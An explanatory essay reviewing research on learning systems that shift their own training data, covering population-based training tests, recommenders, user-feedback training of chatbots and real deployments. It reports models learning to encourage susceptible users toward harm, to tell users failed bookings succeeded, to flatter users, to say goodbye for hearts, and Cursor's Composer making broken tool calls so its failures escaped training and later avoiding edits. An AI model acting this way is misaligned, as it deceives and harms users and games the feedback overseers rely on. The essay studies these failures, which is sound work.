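Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent should cooperate if its discount factor γ is above 0.5. Here γ is 0, so the agent should always defect, even though always defecting earns −0.5 per step and always cooperating would earn 0.

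Cooperation counts as a failure in this test. The test checks whether setting γ to 0 produces a myopic learner, which designers might want because a shift in the data can help the learner only later.

With a plain policy-gradient method, the agents almost always defected. With population-based training (PBT), many cooperated, especially in large populations and with short intervals between rounds of copying. Large populations contain more outliers that happen to cooperate a lot, and short intervals give PBT more chances to copy them.

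### How selection gets round myopia

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations and test each separately. One is that PBT works on a longer timescale than the learners it selects. PBT ranks learners by their reward on the last step of an interval, and that reward depends on what each learner did one step earlier. To isolate this effect, they replaced PBT with an outer policy-gradient learner that maximised the total reward over T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

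But PBT also produced cooperation when it compared learners after every step, likely because successive actions are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its reward now.

The paper illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step, the copy also earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because its last move was a defection. Under these payoffs, both defectors then earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so PBT begins to overwrite the defectors with cooperators.

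Correlation can even mislead a single Q-learner with γ = 0. Its estimate for each action is the average reward that followed. If it had cooperated and defected equally often beforehand, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that has been cooperating for a while mostly gets 0 for cooperating, and one that has been defecting mostly gets −0.5 for defecting. Whenever the estimate for defecting rises above the estimate for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row, gets rewards of −0.5, and the estimate for defecting drops again.

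The agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in 3 of the 5 runs that the paper shows first, and in 10 of 30 runs in a larger set. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs to 50,000 steps, but it depended on an artificial start. They gave the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and set its previous move to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, Q-learning always learned to defect. The PBT failures are more worrying because they occurred without such a start.

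### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates N learners through N copies of the environment. Each learner acts once in one copy and then moves to the next. A learner that cooperates still improves the next reward in that copy, but another learner collects it. Cooperating now lowers a learner's rank, so PBT stops selecting for cooperation. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to a copy before PBT compares the learners.

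Context swapping brought the results of both tests back to nearly the level of plain learners and eliminated the Q-learning failures. It worked least well in the smallest population, 10 learners, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when copying happened after every step.

### A simulated news recommender

The researchers also built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The network learns only to predict the click. Two things then change:

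- The user type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, and more loyal types visit more often.
- The user type's interest in that kind of article rises by 0.003, after which all its interests are rescaled.

The rules of this world make every recommender shift its users, so the experiment tests whether PBT increases the shift. It compares 20 learners with and without PBT in 20 matched trials, with PBT selecting for accuracy every 10 steps.

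With PBT, accuracy improved faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

A better recommender pleases its visitors more, so it will shift its audience faster even if nothing selects for that. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with PBT caused less shift than those without it when accuracy was below 60 percent, but more when it was above. They conclude that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive. This fits the results, but causation is harder to establish here than in the two small tests, because a recommender that happens to lose most of its user types is also left with clicks that are easier to predict. The 60 percent threshold is specific to this toy site, and the pattern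 requires user types to start out about equally common and loyalty to change faster than interests.

Context swapping failed on the news site. The copies of the site start with the same users but soon diverge, so a learner that moves to another copy makes wrong predictions about the users there. Swapping slowed learning when PBT was not used, and it did not noticeably reduce the shift when PBT was used. It seems to suit environments that stay similar, but the more recommenders change their users, the less similar the environments become.

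A recommender that plans ahead can learn to use its influence without an outer loop. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) cites work by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple Q-learning recommender learned to tamper with users' preferences in a simulation where seeing opposing views polarised them. Sparr's own simulation includes agents with rewards designed to make them polarise or depolarise users, which is a different danger because the designers intend the influence.

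### Language models and susceptible users

Language models can also learn from the people who use them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now very old model, on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

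In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Some rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and treat everyone else properly. It recognised them by cues in their descriptions, and the result held even when those descriptions did not call them gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, this model scored no worse than before training.

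That experiment demonstrates targeting, but the model didn't shift its data, because each conversation was a single reply and the susceptible users already liked encouragement. Another setting comes closer to showing such a shift. Its users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and returned after acting on the chatbot's advice. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which led many more users to try it. It got higher ratings by changing what happened to users before they rated it, though Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback is unrealistic.

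They also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, the original model had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, and the filter often failed to remove those conversations. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, helped little with the therapy chatbot, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests.

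Conversations of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour significantly worse. However, training became unstable at that length, so this result is only weak evidence about whether a long horizon is safe.

### Hearts and thumbs

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained models on the reactions of real users. People can attach a heart to a reply from Meta's chatbot, though only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained versions of Llama on that prediction together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the prediction a different weight in each version.

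| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who weren't leaving, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. This model exploited a pattern in old data. Saying goodbye might also change later data by cutting conversations short, but the training didn't reward the model for that.

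OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the other evaluations looked good, and users liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users.

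The episode shows that user ratings can reward agreement, but not that the model gained by making its users fonder of agreement, because ratings from people who already liked agreement would have had the same effect. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, a longer horizon should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but not lasting changes to their tastes. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and that, by the company's figures, GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds.

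Ratings of Anthropic's Claude suggest something similar. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were much lower when users had visibly acted on such advice and regretted it. But companies don't have to train on raw ratings. Anthropic trains a standard preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using that model to pick the best of up to 32 replies changed the rate of disempowering replies little.

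A/B tests add a further risk because they can act like the outer loop of PBT. A company gives each version its own group of users and keeps the version with the best figures. If a test lasts long enough for a version to change its users in ways that raise its figures, the comparison favours that version, even when training counts only immediate ratings. The company could check for this by moving some users between versions during the test, as in context swapping. If a version did well only with users it had kept for weeks, it would have either changed them or helped them in ways that take time, and someone would have to read the conversations to find out which.

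### A coding agent that kept its failures out of the data

The clearest case from a deployed product involves no change in users. In March 2026 Cursor, the company behind the Tab completion tool, published *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which describes how it trains its coding agent Composer on live use. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, and then updates, tests and deploys the model. In an A/B test, this raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 percent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

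Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. At first, Cursor discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a negative reward.

An agent can learn to make broken calls without ever training on one, probably because training makes valid calls less likely. Suppose that on a hard task the agent makes a valid call with probability 0.9 and a broken one with probability 0.1. Valid attempts mostly fail, and each failure makes a valid call less likely. The two probabilities add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely, and the agent is never penalized for them because they are not in its training data. On easy tasks, valid calls succeed and become more common. The agent therefore ends up breaking its calls mainly on tasks where it would otherwise have failed.

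Here the agent's actions determined which of its experiences became training data, and training favoured actions that kept bad experiences out. Making the agent myopic would not prevent this, because the benefit is immediate. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples.

Composer later began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of the questions were useful, but the reward never favoured going back to editing, and the share of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

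Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users have work to finish and will complain. That holds for bad edits, but complaints about the broken calls could not correct the model while Cursor was discarding those examples.

### Training a chatbot to bring people back

In Krueger and colleagues' tests, designers want to hide the incentive to affect future data, but some companies now deliberately train for users' later behaviour. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The model made 39 predictions about what real users would do next, such as reporting an insight, complaining or returning within a number of days. The researchers then used a weighted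 sum of these predictions to score possible replies.

The researchers first compared different weights in simulated dialogues. Choosing replies only by their predicted effect on whether users returned raised predicted retention little, because a single reply hardly changes whether someone comes back days later. A combination of 26 signals raised it more than twice as much. Choosing replies only to win the user's agreement achieved 95 percent of the combination's gain, but simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Rewarding long messages led to more distress and rumination.

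The training method also mattered. When the researchers optimised the same combination with online RL, Ash's replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. For the deployed version, they used a less resource-intensive method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This version significantly increased long-term retention in a live A/B test.

Retention also affects the next round of data, since people who leave Ash stop producing any. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to influence who stays is deliberately revealed. The live test is good evidence that the new policy made more people return, but they may return because the chatbot helps them or because they have come to depend on it. Zhu and colleagues point to an association between using Ash and improvement in depression symptoms, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

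### Goblins, changing users and self-training

A model's outputs can also spread through later training data when no person or learner benefits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that style happened to favour creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained two-thirds of the mentions of goblins.

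The habit spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more often. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a style, the model's outputs pick up a verbal tic, and some of those outputs become examples for further fine-tuning. The reward favoured goblins at the start, but no model received more reward as a result of its successor learning from its outputs, so the spread between models was ADS without exploitation.

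Changes in who gives feedback are harder to classify. *Who's in Charge?* also examined more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the share with disempowerment potential rose. The rise may have occurred because new models attracted different users or prompted different people to leave ratings, or because existing users became more willing to discuss personal problems, but the study cannot separate these causes. If new models changed who rates them, a preference model trained on those ratings would learn from a different group of people, though nothing suggests that training selected for that change.

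Other researchers use self-selection to train models. In *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026), a small language model writes code to free up storage space in a network of simulated computers. The system keeps only the attempts that gain space and fine-tunes the model on them, along with some older examples. The fine-tuned model then produces the next set of attempts. In separate tests, one line of models freed an average of 5.2 gigabytes per run before the first round of training, 18.1 after the first round and 25.6 after the twelfth.

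Dodgson and colleagues argue that this design makes it impossible to game a proxy, because only actions with real and lasting effects become training data. The design would discard a plausible plan that frees no space. But free space is still a proxy for whatever the computers are for, and code that deletes something valuable counts as a success if it frees enough space. The effects also don't always last, because the system generates a new network when the model has broken the old one too badly to keep using it.
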